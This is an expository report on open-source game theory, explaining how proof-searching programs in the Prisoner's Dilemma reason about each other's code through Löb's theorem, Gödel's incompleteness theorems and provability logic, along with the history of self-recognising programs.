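# What Proof-Searching Agents Can and Cannot Prove About Each Other's Searches

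## The game, the programs and the search for proofs

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) named the field in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. A program in such a game can search for a proof that its opponent will take a certain action, then choose its own action based on whether it finds one. If the opponent does the same, each program is trying to prove something about the other's search. Logic limits what such proofs can establish, most of all when a search finds nothing. These limits affect an old argument in game theory, that two agents in the same position will act alike, because proving this about proof-searching agents requires reasoning about what their searches find.

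### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs

Most of the work uses a single game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get the credit for discovering it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent. In the one-shot version, two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

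| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. It gives each player 0, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 2.

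Now suppose each player submits a program. A computer runs each program with the other's source code as input, and the program's output is that player's action. If A(B) is program A's action when given program B's code, the outcome is the pair (A(B), B(A)), with payoffs given by the table. The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, so a match between them gives CooperateBot −1 and DefectBot 3. Programs usually also have access to their own source code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) treats this access as a convenience, because a programmer can always write a program that reproduces its own text, known as a quine.

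In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined a pair of programs (p₁, p₂) as a program equilibrium if neither player can get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. For player 1, this means that U₁(q, p₂) ≤ U₁(p₁, p₂) for every program q, where U₁ is player 1's payoff from the programs' actions. The condition for player 2 is analogous. A program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Two DefectBots form one, and so do two copies of a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Each copy earns 2, and if a player submits anything else, the opponent defects and the player earns at most 0. Mutual cooperation becomes stable here because a change of program can also change the opponent's action, which a change of action in the original game cannot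 do.

Equilibrium alone rules out little. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium exists for every pair of expected payoffs that the players could reach by randomising their choices independently, provided each player gets at least the payoff a hostile opponent could hold them to, which is 0 in the table above. Critch and colleagues therefore start by asking what two particular programs will do when they meet. They argue that designers who cannot foresee the outcome of one match can hardly be in equilibrium with each other.

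A match has an outcome only if both programs produce an action. Tennenholtz ensured this by using a programming language without loops, and added that in any other language each program must reach an action whatever the other players submit. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* also allows programs that never halt, and counts some default, such as D, as their action. CooperateBot obviously halts, but a program that searches for proofs might not.

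### Proofs that a machine can check

The obvious way for a program to predict its opponent's move is to run the opponent's code, but if both programs start this way, neither ever reaches an answer. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) mentions this regress and uses proofs instead.

A formal theory has an exactly specified language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite string of symbols that lists sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A machine can therefore check a proof line by line.

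The theory in most of this literature is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. A few of its axioms describe zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction: if a formula holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, one for each formula, but a program can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

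PA is about numbers, so a program's text must be encoded as a number before PA can be used to reason about it. The steps of a computation are then operations on such numbers, which arithmetic can describe. "B cooperates with A" therefore translates into an arithmetical sentence, which PA may be able to prove. Proofs can be encoded in the same way, so for each sentence φ there is also an arithmetical sentence □φ, meaning "some number encodes a proof of φ". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses that "PA proves φ" and □φ belong to different levels. The first is a claim that people make about PA from outside, while the second is a sentence in PA's own language and can occur as a line in a PA proof. Adding a length limit to □φ gives □ₖφ, meaning "φ has a proof of length at most k".

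Whether an agent can rely on the proofs it finds depends on the theory. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so an agent using one could "prove" that DefectBot cooperates. A theory of arithmetic is sound if every sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true. But adding the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction" to PA gives a theory that is consistent, by a theorem of Gödel's, and not sound. Agents need soundness, at least for sentences about what programs do, so that if A finds a proof that B cooperates, B does cooperate. The literature takes PA to be sound.

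Critch and colleagues wrote out the search in Python. One function generates every string of characters up to a given length, from shortest to longest and alphabetically within each length. A second function, which they describe but do not write out, checks whether a string is a valid proof of the target sentence. The search passes each string to the checker, returns "True" at the first valid proof, and returns "False" if there is none. Python has 100 printable characters, so there are about 10²⁰ strings of up to ten characters, and each further character multiplies the number by 100. Nobody could run such a search at the lengths that matter. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove theorems about what their programs would do instead of running the searches.

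### Searches that stop and searches that do not

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues studied, cooperates if it finds a PA proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Its search has no length limit. There is a proof that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot. Because that proof is a finite string, it has a definite place in the list FairBot searches, so FairBot reaches it, stops and cooperates.

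When FairBot plays DefectBot, the target sentence is false, so PA, which is sound, cannot prove it. FairBot keeps checking longer and longer strings forever and never reaches the instruction "otherwise defect". Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by formally defining their agents as formulas of arithmetic. FairBot then cooperates with an opponent if a certain sentence is true and defects if it is false, without any computation having to finish.

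FairBot_k is the same program, but it searches only proofs of length at most k. There are finitely many strings to try, so a computer could in principle run it. It always reaches an action, and it defects against DefectBot.

| | Target has a proof within the limits | Target has no such proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Unbounded search** | Stops with the proof | Runs forever |
| **Search with budget k** | Stops with the proof | Stops empty-handed |

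Levine calls FairBot_k the "terminating version" of FairBot. "The search terminates" can mean that the procedure stops running or that it finds a proof. An unbounded search stops exactly when it finds a proof, so proving that it stops amounts to proving that the target is provable. A bounded search stops whether or not it finds a proof. Anyone, including the opponent, can know in advance that it will stop, but this doesn't help them predict the action that follows, which depends on whether the search found a proof.

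A failed proof search is weak evidence about whether the target sentence is true. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with CUPOD(k), a program that defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. DefectBot always defects, but CUPOD(10) cooperates with it and gets a payoff of −1, because ten characters are too few for any proof that DefectBot defects. CUPOD(10⁹) can consider proofs up to about 200,000 pages long, so it finds one and defects.

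### Why failure is harder to establish than success

Anyone can confirm that a search succeeded by running the checker on a single string, the proof it found. Checking a given proof is a finite computation, and PA can reproduce any finite computation step by step. So whenever φ has a proof, PA also proves □φ.

A search fails when no string within its limits is the proof it is looking for. An unbounded search has infinitely many strings to check, and no general method can replace checking them all. This follows from a basic fact of computability theory, which is that a machine can list the provable sentences of PA, but no machine can decide, for every sentence, whether it is provable. If a second machine could list all the unprovable sentences, we could decide whether any sentence is provable by running both machines and waiting to see which one lists it. So no procedure can confirm every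 failure, though PA may be able to prove that some particular search fails.

A search bounded by k has only finitely many strings to check, so if it fails, PA can in principle prove this by going through them all. But such a proof is vastly longer than k. A failure certificate is a proof, inside the theory, that a given search fails. The practical question is how short a failure certificate can be.

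Duclaux and colleagues warn against running together three statements about a sentence φ and a budget k:

- φ has no proof of length at most k.
- The negation of φ has a proof of length at most k.
- The theory proves that φ has no proof of length at most k.

Given soundness, either a short proof of the negation or a failure certificate guarantees that the search for φ fails. A failed search does not guarantee a short refutation or a short certificate. A refutation also differs from a certificate, most clearly when the search is unbounded. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but, as Barasz and colleagues point out, PA cannot prove that it has no proof of "DefectBot cooperates". Such a proof would amount to PA proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible if PA is consistent.

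This matters to an agent when its opponent's action depends on a failed search. In an example from Duclaux and colleagues, agent A is FairBot_k and agent B is a program they call CupodTrollBot. B searches, within the same budget k, for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CUPOD(k). It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. A is not CUPOD(k), so the statement B is trying to prove is false, and a sound theory cannot prove it. B's search therefore fails and B cooperates, whatever the budget.

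A cooperates only if some proof of at most k symbols ends in "B cooperates with A". That sentence is true only because B's search fails, so the proof must show, in at most k symbols, that no string of at most k symbols proves a certain false sentence. The reasoning in the previous paragraph was short because it assumed that the theory is sound. That assumption is not among PA's axioms, and A can use only what PA proves. If a short enough proof exists, A finds it and both programs get 2. If none exists, A defects and gets 3, while B, which cooperates either way, gets −1. Duclaux and colleagues could not determine which of these happens.

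## 1931 to 1976: what arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

If a bounded search fails, PA can prove that it does, though the proof may be enormous. But unless PA is inconsistent, there is no sentence φ for which it can prove that an unbounded search for a proof of φ fails. This follows in a few lines from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Later work on the theorem produced a mechanical method for determining what happens when two unbounded searches each look for a proof about the other.

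The formula ¬φ means "not φ", φ ∧ ψ means "φ and ψ", φ → ψ means "if φ then ψ", and φ ↔ ψ means "φ if and only if ψ". The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed false sentence such as 0 = 1. So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and Con(PA), the sentence that PA is consistent, is ¬□⊥.

### Turning proofs into numbers

Arithmetic can refer to a proof only if the proof has a number. In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems*, Gödel (1931) gave each basic symbol a number and encoded a string of symbols as a product of powers of the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, with the symbols' numbers as the exponents. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the successor symbol S has the number 3. The string S0, the formal name of the number one, then has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can recover the string from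 its code. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a code in the same way, with the formulas' codes as the exponents.

Gödel then used 45 definitions to build the arithmetical relation "x encodes a proof of the formula with code y". Wherever one of these definitions uses "some number" or "every number", it sets an upper limit on that number. A machine can therefore decide whether the relation holds between two given numbers by checking finitely many cases. The 46th definition makes a formula provable if some x encodes a proof of it, with no upper limit on x. Later authors write provability as □.

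Gödel worked with a system that combined Peano's axioms with the logic of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. He pointed out that his argument requires only that a machine can recognise the system's axioms and rules, and that the system can express every relation of a certain computable kind. PA meets both conditions.

### Sentences about their own codes

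A sentence of arithmetic, like a program, can contain a description of its own text. The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula F(x) there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the formal name of ψ's code. Critch (2016) proves a more general version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The basic case goes as follows.

Substituting the code of a formula θ(x) for x gives the sentence θ(⌜θ⌝). Let e be the function that takes the code of θ to the code of θ(⌜θ⌝). A machine can compute e, so PA can express it. Now let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)), and let ψ be the sentence β(⌜β⌝). By the definition of β, ψ amounts to F(e(⌜β⌝)). But e(⌜β⌝) is the code of β(⌜β⌝), which is ψ. So PA proves that ψ holds if and only if F holds of ψ's code.

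If F(x) is "x is not the code of a provable sentence", the lemma gives a sentence G such that PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, so G is true exactly when the search for a proof of G fails. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, as it does for every sentence that has a proof. From □G and the equivalence, PA would then prove ¬G, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, G has no proof, the search for one runs forever, and G is true.

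PA cannot prove that it fails to prove G, because a proof of ¬□G would give a proof of G. To show the same for every sentence that PA fails to prove, we need some general rules for reasoning with □.

### Löb's theorem

Three rules, known as the *derivability conditions*, are enough. They hold for all sentences φ and ψ.

- **D1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- **D2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
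- **D3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because checking a given proof is a finite computation. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 carried out inside PA. PA can prove that if a statement has a proof, then there is also a proof that it has one. For a search with a budget, the corresponding rules must track how much each step lengthens the proof.

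The list does not include □φ → φ, "if φ is provable then φ". Every sentence of this form is true if PA is sound, but Martin Löb showed that PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ.

His starting point was a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. Does PA prove H? Nothing obvious decides it. If H has a proof then H is true, and if H has no proof then H is false, and neither case leads to a contradiction. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved that H is provable. His first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the general statement:

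**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

For the proof, assume that PA proves □φ → φ. PA then proves each of the following lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma, which supplies ψ |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Line 1, left to right, and D1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Line 2 and D2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Line 3 and D2 again |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
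| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Line 6 and the assumption |
| 8 | ψ | Line 7 and line 1, right to left |
| 9 | □ψ | Line 8 and D1 |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

The first six lines hold for any φ, and the assumption isn't used until line 7. A version of this argument also works inside PA, so PA proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is the formalised version of Löb's theorem.

The sentence ψ in line 1 comes from a paradox that Löb describes at the end of his paper. For any sentence A, let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. But that is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The same reasoning "proves" every sentence. Löb's proof avoids the paradox by replacing "true" with "provable". Although "φ is true" always implies φ, PA does not prove □φ → φ for every φ, so the argument works only for sentences where PA does prove it.

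### PA never proves that an unbounded search fails

Now let φ be ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA). By Löb's theorem, if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem*.

Gödel himself started instead from his proof that G is unprovable, which assumes only that the system is consistent. He observed that the system can reproduce this proof. For PA, this means that PA proves Con(PA) → ¬□G, and hence Con(PA) → G. If PA proved Con(PA), it would also prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Gödel only sketched this argument and promised the details in a second paper, which he never published.

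The result about failed searches needs one more step. A contradiction implies everything, so PA proves ⊥ → φ for every φ. By D1 and D2, PA also proves □⊥ → □φ. Turned round, this is

¬□φ → ¬□⊥, or ¬□φ → Con(PA).

If even one sentence has no proof in PA, then PA is consistent. Gödel's paper defines a consistent system as one in which some formula is unprovable. So if PA proved ¬□φ for even one φ, it would prove Con(PA), and by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

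The second incompleteness theorem shows that PA can never prove that a search for a PA proof will fail, even when the failure is as obvious as that of the search for a proof of 0 = 1. Computability theory alone left open whether PA could prove this for a few particular searches.

By contrast, when the search for φ succeeds, PA proves □φ, by D1. Since PA is sound, it proves □φ only then. An agent that cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that its opponent's unbounded search fails will never cooperate, whatever the opponent is searching for, because no such proof exists.

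PA can prove this limitation about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that □¬□φ → □χ is derivable for any φ and χ, so if PA proves that some search fails, then PA proves everything. Applying D1 and D2 to ¬□φ → ¬□⊥ gives □¬□φ → □¬□⊥. The formalised Löb's theorem then leads from □¬□⊥ to □⊥, and □⊥ implies □χ.

### Models in which everything is "provable"

The same limit has a second explanation, in terms of models. A *model* of PA is any collection of objects, with operations that serve as addition and multiplication, in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, but there are others. Gödel had proved shortly before that every consistent theory of this kind has a model. A sentence is provable in PA if and only if it is true in all of PA's models.

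Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding the axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA does not produce a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore has a model, which is also a model of PA and in which □⊥ is true. PA proves □⊥ → □φ for every φ, so in this model every sentence □φ is true and every sentence ¬□φ is false. PA therefore proves no sentence of the form ¬□φ.

A model of PA can contain a "proof" of 0 = 1 even though no such proof exists. In such a model, some object c satisfies the formula "x encodes a proof of 0 = 1". This c cannot be any of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, because for each ordinary number n, PA proves by a finite check that n does not encode such a proof, and everything PA proves is true in the model. So c is larger than every ordinary number. The "proof" it encodes has infinitely many lines, and nobody could write it down. PA's axioms cannot exclude objects like c, because no formula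 of arithmetic picks out exactly the ordinary numbers in every model.

PA can thus prove, for each individual string, that it is not a proof of 0 = 1, but it cannot prove the general statement that no string is. A search limited to an ordinary budget k avoids the problem, because a finite list of strings cannot contain any extra objects.

### A logic for □

Most of these arguments used only D1, D2, D3 and Löb's theorem, and none of the details of how proofs turn into numbers. *Provability logic* studies □ at this level. Its standard system is GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters such as p and q, the symbol ⊥, the ordinary logical connectives and □. Its axioms are all the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic, together with two schemes:

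- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

The two rules are: from A and A → B, infer B; and from A, infer □A. The formula □A → □□A, which corresponds to D3, is not an axiom because it follows from the axioms and these rules.

To read a GL formula as a statement about PA, we replace each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and read □ as "PA proves". Everything GL proves becomes a theorem of PA under every such reading, because GL's axioms and rules correspond to facts we have already seen. Solovay (1976), in *Provability interpretations of modal logic*, proved the much harder converse, that GL proves a formula if every reading of it is a theorem of PA. GL therefore includes every general principle about provability that its language can express and PA can prove. Solovay also showed that a machine can decide which formulas GL proves, although no machine can decide which sentences of arithmetic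 PA proves.

His proof uses diagrams called *Kripke frames*. A frame is a set of "worlds", some of which are accessible from others. Each letter is true or false at each world, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. For GL, accessibility must be transitive, meaning that if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w. No path from world to world can be infinite. Every path therefore ends at a world from which nothing is accessible, where □A is true for every A, including ⊥. These final worlds behave like the models in which everything is "provable".

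If GL does not prove a formula A, there is a finite frame with a first world at which A is false. *The Logic of Provability* (Japaridze and de Jongh, 1998) sets out how Solovay turned this frame into sentences of arithmetic. He added a starting world 0, from which all the others are accessible, and defined a function h that begins there and goes through the proofs of PA in order. Whenever h reaches a proof that it will not end up at some world w accessible from its current position, it moves to w. A version of the diagonal lemma allows h to refer to itself. The frame is finite, so h must eventually stop moving. Since PA is sound, h never leaves world 0, but for each of the other worlds, PA cannot rule out that h ends up there. Solovay then read each letter as "h ends up at a world where this letter is true". This makes A a sentence that is false if h ends up at the frame's original first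 world. PA cannot rule that out, so it does not prove the sentence.

Solovay also found which formulas are *true* under every reading, whether or not PA proves them. They are the formulas that follow from theorems of GL and instances of □A → A, without further use of the rule that leads from A to □A. One of them is Con(PA), which is true but not provable in PA. The difference between truth and provability matters for agents because a program's action depends on what its search actually finds.

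### Solving for self-referring sentences

The sentence G solves the equation p ↔ ¬□p, and H solves p ↔ □p. The *fixed-point theorem*, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, shows how to solve such equations in general. If every occurrence of p in a formula A(p) is inside the scope of a □, then there is a formula B, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Any two solutions are provably equivalent. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, regards the theorem as the most striking application of modal logic to formal provability.

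For p ↔ ¬□p the solution is ¬□⊥. So Gödel's sentence G, which we built by having a formula refer to its own code, is provably equivalent to Con(PA), which involves no self-reference. For p ↔ □p the solution is any provable sentence, which answers Henkin's question again.

The theorem also holds for several equations at once. *A primer on provability logic*, written for researchers who study proof-searching agents, states this version and adds that uniqueness holds for sentences of arithmetic. If two lists of sentences satisfy the same equations provably in PA, then PA proves each sentence in the first list equivalent to its counterpart in the second.

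When a formula contains no letters, there is an easy way to calculate with it. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, shows that every such formula is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, joined by ordinary connectives. Its truth at a world depends only on the length of the longest path from that world. We can therefore replace all the frames by a single chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2, …, in which the worlds accessible from world n are those with smaller numbers. The rule for □ becomes:

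*□A is true at world n if A is true at worlds 0, 1, …, n − 1.*

World 0 has no earlier worlds to check, so every □A is true there. The truth of □A at a world depends only on earlier worlds, so an equation with its letters inside boxes determines its solution one world at a time. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes a similar procedure for computing fixed points.

If p ↔ ¬□p, then p is false at world 0, because □p is true there. At every later world, □p requires p to be true at world 0, so □p is false and p is true. The table gives this result and some others.

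| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | |
| p, where p ↔ □p | true | true | true | true | provable |
| p, where p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| p, where p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | false | □⊥ |

A sentence is provable in PA if its row is "true" at every world. It is true of the natural numbers if its row is "true" from some world onwards. This is because □⊥, □□⊥ and the rest are all false, given that PA is sound, and each is false at all but finitely many worlds.

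The last row describes a search for a proof of its own failure. If p is "this search succeeds", then p holds exactly if PA proves ¬p. The solution is □⊥, so the search succeeds only if PA is inconsistent. The search therefore fails, but PA cannot prove this.

### Theories above PA

We believe that PA is consistent, so we can add Con(PA) as an axiom, which gives PA+1. Adding Con(PA+1) gives PA+2, and so on. Barasz and colleagues write the new axiom of PA+1 as ¬□⊥ and the new axiom of PA+2 as ¬□□⊥, adding one □ at each further step. If PA is sound, so is every theory in this tower, since each new axiom is true. On the chain, the new axiom of PA+n is false at worlds 0 to n − 1 and true from world n onwards. PA+n therefore proves a sentence without letters if and only if the sentence is true at world n and all later worlds.

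PA+1 can prove that many PA searches fail. Suppose PA refutes a sentence φ, such as "DefectBot cooperates". PA can then prove that if it also proved φ, it would be inconsistent. PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves ¬□φ, which PA cannot do.

PA+1 still cannot prove that certain searches fail. The search for a PA proof of □⊥ fails because □⊥ is false and PA is sound, but the sentence that expresses this failure, ¬□□⊥, is false at world 1, so it is first provable in PA+2. PA+1 also cannot prove that any unbounded search through its own proofs fails. PA has the same limitation with its own proofs, because the derivability conditions hold for both theories. An agent can be certain that such a search fails only if it reasons in a stronger theory than the one being searched.

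### Two searches aimed at each other

Let A and B be two unbounded searches through the proofs of PA. Let a be the sentence "search A succeeds", and let b be "search B succeeds".

If each search looks for a proof that the other succeeds, then PA proves a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. Two FairBots playing each other are an example. Barasz and colleagues show that both searches succeed, even though each seems to depend on the other finishing first. It would not be obviously contradictory for both to run forever, since if neither a nor b has a proof, then both are false, as the equations require.

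1. PA proves □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b), since a proof of "a and b" yields a proof of each.
2. By the two equations, □b gives a and □a gives b, so PA proves (□a ∧ □b) → (a ∧ b).
3. Together these give □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a ∧ b.

PA therefore contains a proof of b, which A finds, and a proof of a, which B finds. The argument holds even if A and B have different code or go through the proofs in different orders.

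**Each looks for a proof that the other fails.** Now PA proves a ↔ □¬b and b ↔ □¬a. Both searches fail, because each could succeed only if PA proved that the other fails, and PA cannot prove that an unbounded search fails. This rules out the outcome where one search succeeds and the other fails, though that outcome seems at first to fit the equations.

1. Suppose a. Then □¬b.
2. PA proves that ¬b is equivalent to ¬□¬a, so it follows that □¬□¬a. This means that PA proves that some search fails.
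3. As PA can itself prove, this would make PA inconsistent. So PA proves a → □⊥.
4. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent it proves everything, including ¬b. So PA proves □⊥ → a.

Hence PA proves a ↔ □⊥, and by the same argument b ↔ □⊥. Since PA is consistent, both searches fail. PA can prove neither failure, because ¬a and ¬b are each equivalent to Con(PA). PA+1 proves both. If both searches went through the proofs of PA+1, they would still fail, because the same argument applies to PA+1.

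PA cannot prove how either of these searches turns out, but it does prove a ↔ b, that both turn out the same way. More generally, the symmetry argument is a theorem for unbounded searches if the equation for b is the equation for a with the two letters exchanged, and every letter is inside a □. The pair (b, a) then satisfies the same equations as the pair (a, b), so PA proves a ↔ b by the uniqueness of fixed points.

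It depends on both searches using the same theory. Suppose A and B again look for proofs of each other's failure, but A searches the proofs of PA+1 and B searches those of PA. On the chain, "PA+1 proves φ" is true at world n if φ is true at worlds 1 to n − 1, since the axiom Con(PA) excludes world 0.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: PA+1 proves ¬b | true | true | true | true |
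| b: PA proves ¬a | true | false | false | false |

A's condition holds vacuously at world 1, so a is true there. B's condition requires a to be false at world 0, but a is true there, so b is false at every world from 1 on. A therefore finds a proof that B fails, and B searches forever. The two programs have the same goal with the roles exchanged, but a single extra axiom gives them opposite outcomes.

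## 1984 to 2010: from identical code to proofs about the opponent

Game theorists argued from symmetry long before anyone had a theorem about it. Their argument was about people, and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traced it to Anatol Rapoport's *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966). Suppose both players are completely rational and each knows this about the other. The first player can reason that the second is very similar and in the same situation, so will reach the same decision, much as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Either both will cooperate or both will defect. Each does better if both cooperate, so the first player should cooperate.

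The usual argument for defecting is that it always yields a higher payoff when the other player's choice is held fixed. The symmetry argument instead requires the second player's action to match the first player's, whichever action the first player picks. Being in the same position does not guarantee this match.

### Why the same position does not fix the same action

Two students agree about a sum because it has one correct answer and both know how to calculate it, whereas people disagree about the correct answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of reasoning "superrationality", thought it was enough for the players to know that they had similar abilities. Barasz and colleagues describe this view as controversial. Howard remarked that most players in a tournament of Hofstadter's defected, apparently because they accepted the usual argument for defecting.

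Knowing that the players will act alike does not settle what they should do, either. In Rapoport's later essay *Prisoner's Dilemma*, one prisoner works out that confessing is better whatever the partner does. The partner, in the same situation, reasons the same way and confesses too, which is bad for both. If the players act alike because both follow the usual argument for defection, their similarity gives neither a reason to think that changing their own mind would change the other's.

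The economist Ken Binmore objected that rational players must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently. He compared players who cannot to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly. Binmore considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. He also suggested modelling players as machines that exchange their code numbers before the game, which gave Howard a setting in which "similar" could be defined exactly.

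### Programs that recognise their own text

To avoid the "murky waters" of free will and backwards causation, Howard replaced the people with programs in an imaginary tournament. Each program can read its opponent's code but has no other way to identify the opponent. Howard's entry, MIRROR, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Players get 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If five MIRRORs and five DefectBots all play each other once, each MIRROR gets 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13 points and each DefectBot gets 9.

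To recognise itself, a program needs a description of its own text, which seems to require a description of that description, and so on. Howard solved this by writing a set of instructions followed by a copy of them in quotation marks. The instructions tell the reader to check that the candidate begins with the quoted text and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks. His BASIC version has 37 lines: 18 instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a final END. It goes through its stored lines twice, comparing them first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data.

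Just before his paper went to print, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had found the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, note that McAfee worked in the language of recursion theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They call any program of this kind CliqueBot.

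The symmetry argument's doubtful premise, that A(B) = B(A), becomes trivial when two copies of a program meet. If B is the same text as A, both sides are A(A), so the proof takes one line and doesn't assume rationality. This holds for any program that doesn't use randomness, including DefectBot, so identical code guarantees matching actions but doesn't favour cooperation. Two copies of MIRROR cooperate because its rule is to cooperate with identical code, and this rule also makes the pair a program equilibrium.

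The one-line proof also requires the two programs to receive the same input. Tennenholtz, who rediscovered the copy program in 2004, used this fact to go beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his general construction, all the players submit the same text, but the text can refer to "my index", the number of the player running it, so identical programs can take different actions. If every text matches, player 1 carries out the first part of an agreed plan, player 2 the second, and so on. If one player's text differs, the others play whatever holds that player to the lowest payoff.

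Conversely, the players' actions can match even when their positions are unequal. Howard imagined a program on a fast computer that always has time to calculate what a program on a slow computer will do, and then does the same. As in the symmetry argument, the slow program can only bring about mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so it does best to cooperate.

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allowed arbitrary programs, including those with the loops Tennenholtz had banned, but multiplied each program's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps it takes and δ is slightly below 1. A program that never halts gets nothing. Fortnow's programs still begin by checking the opponent's code against a fixed pattern. If the code fails the check, they simulate the opponent and choose the action that minimizes the opponent's payoff. If it passes, they combine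 a random string stored in their own code with one stored in the opponent's, and use the result to choose a pair of actions. The pattern fixes everything except the random string, so programs that match it can differ only there.

### What one added comment does

Comments in code are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. Let M′ be the copy program M with one comment added. When M and M′ play each other, each compares the other's text with its own, finds a difference and defects. With the payoffs from the start of the report, each gets 0, whereas two copies of M, or two copies of M′, would get 2 each.

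That assumes M′ compares its opponent with its own new text. In Howard's BASIC version, the programmer must also make the change in the stored data. If the programmer forgets, M′ still compares its opponent with the old text, so it cooperates with M, which defects. M′ then gets −1 and M gets 3. Two copies of this faulty M′ defect against each other.

Howard himself noticed that inserting extra spaces into one line and updating the stored data gives a new self-recognising program, so anyone can make as many of these as they like. Each cooperates with its own type and defects against all the others, although they are almost identical. Critch calls a test for equal programs a fragile condition for cooperation.

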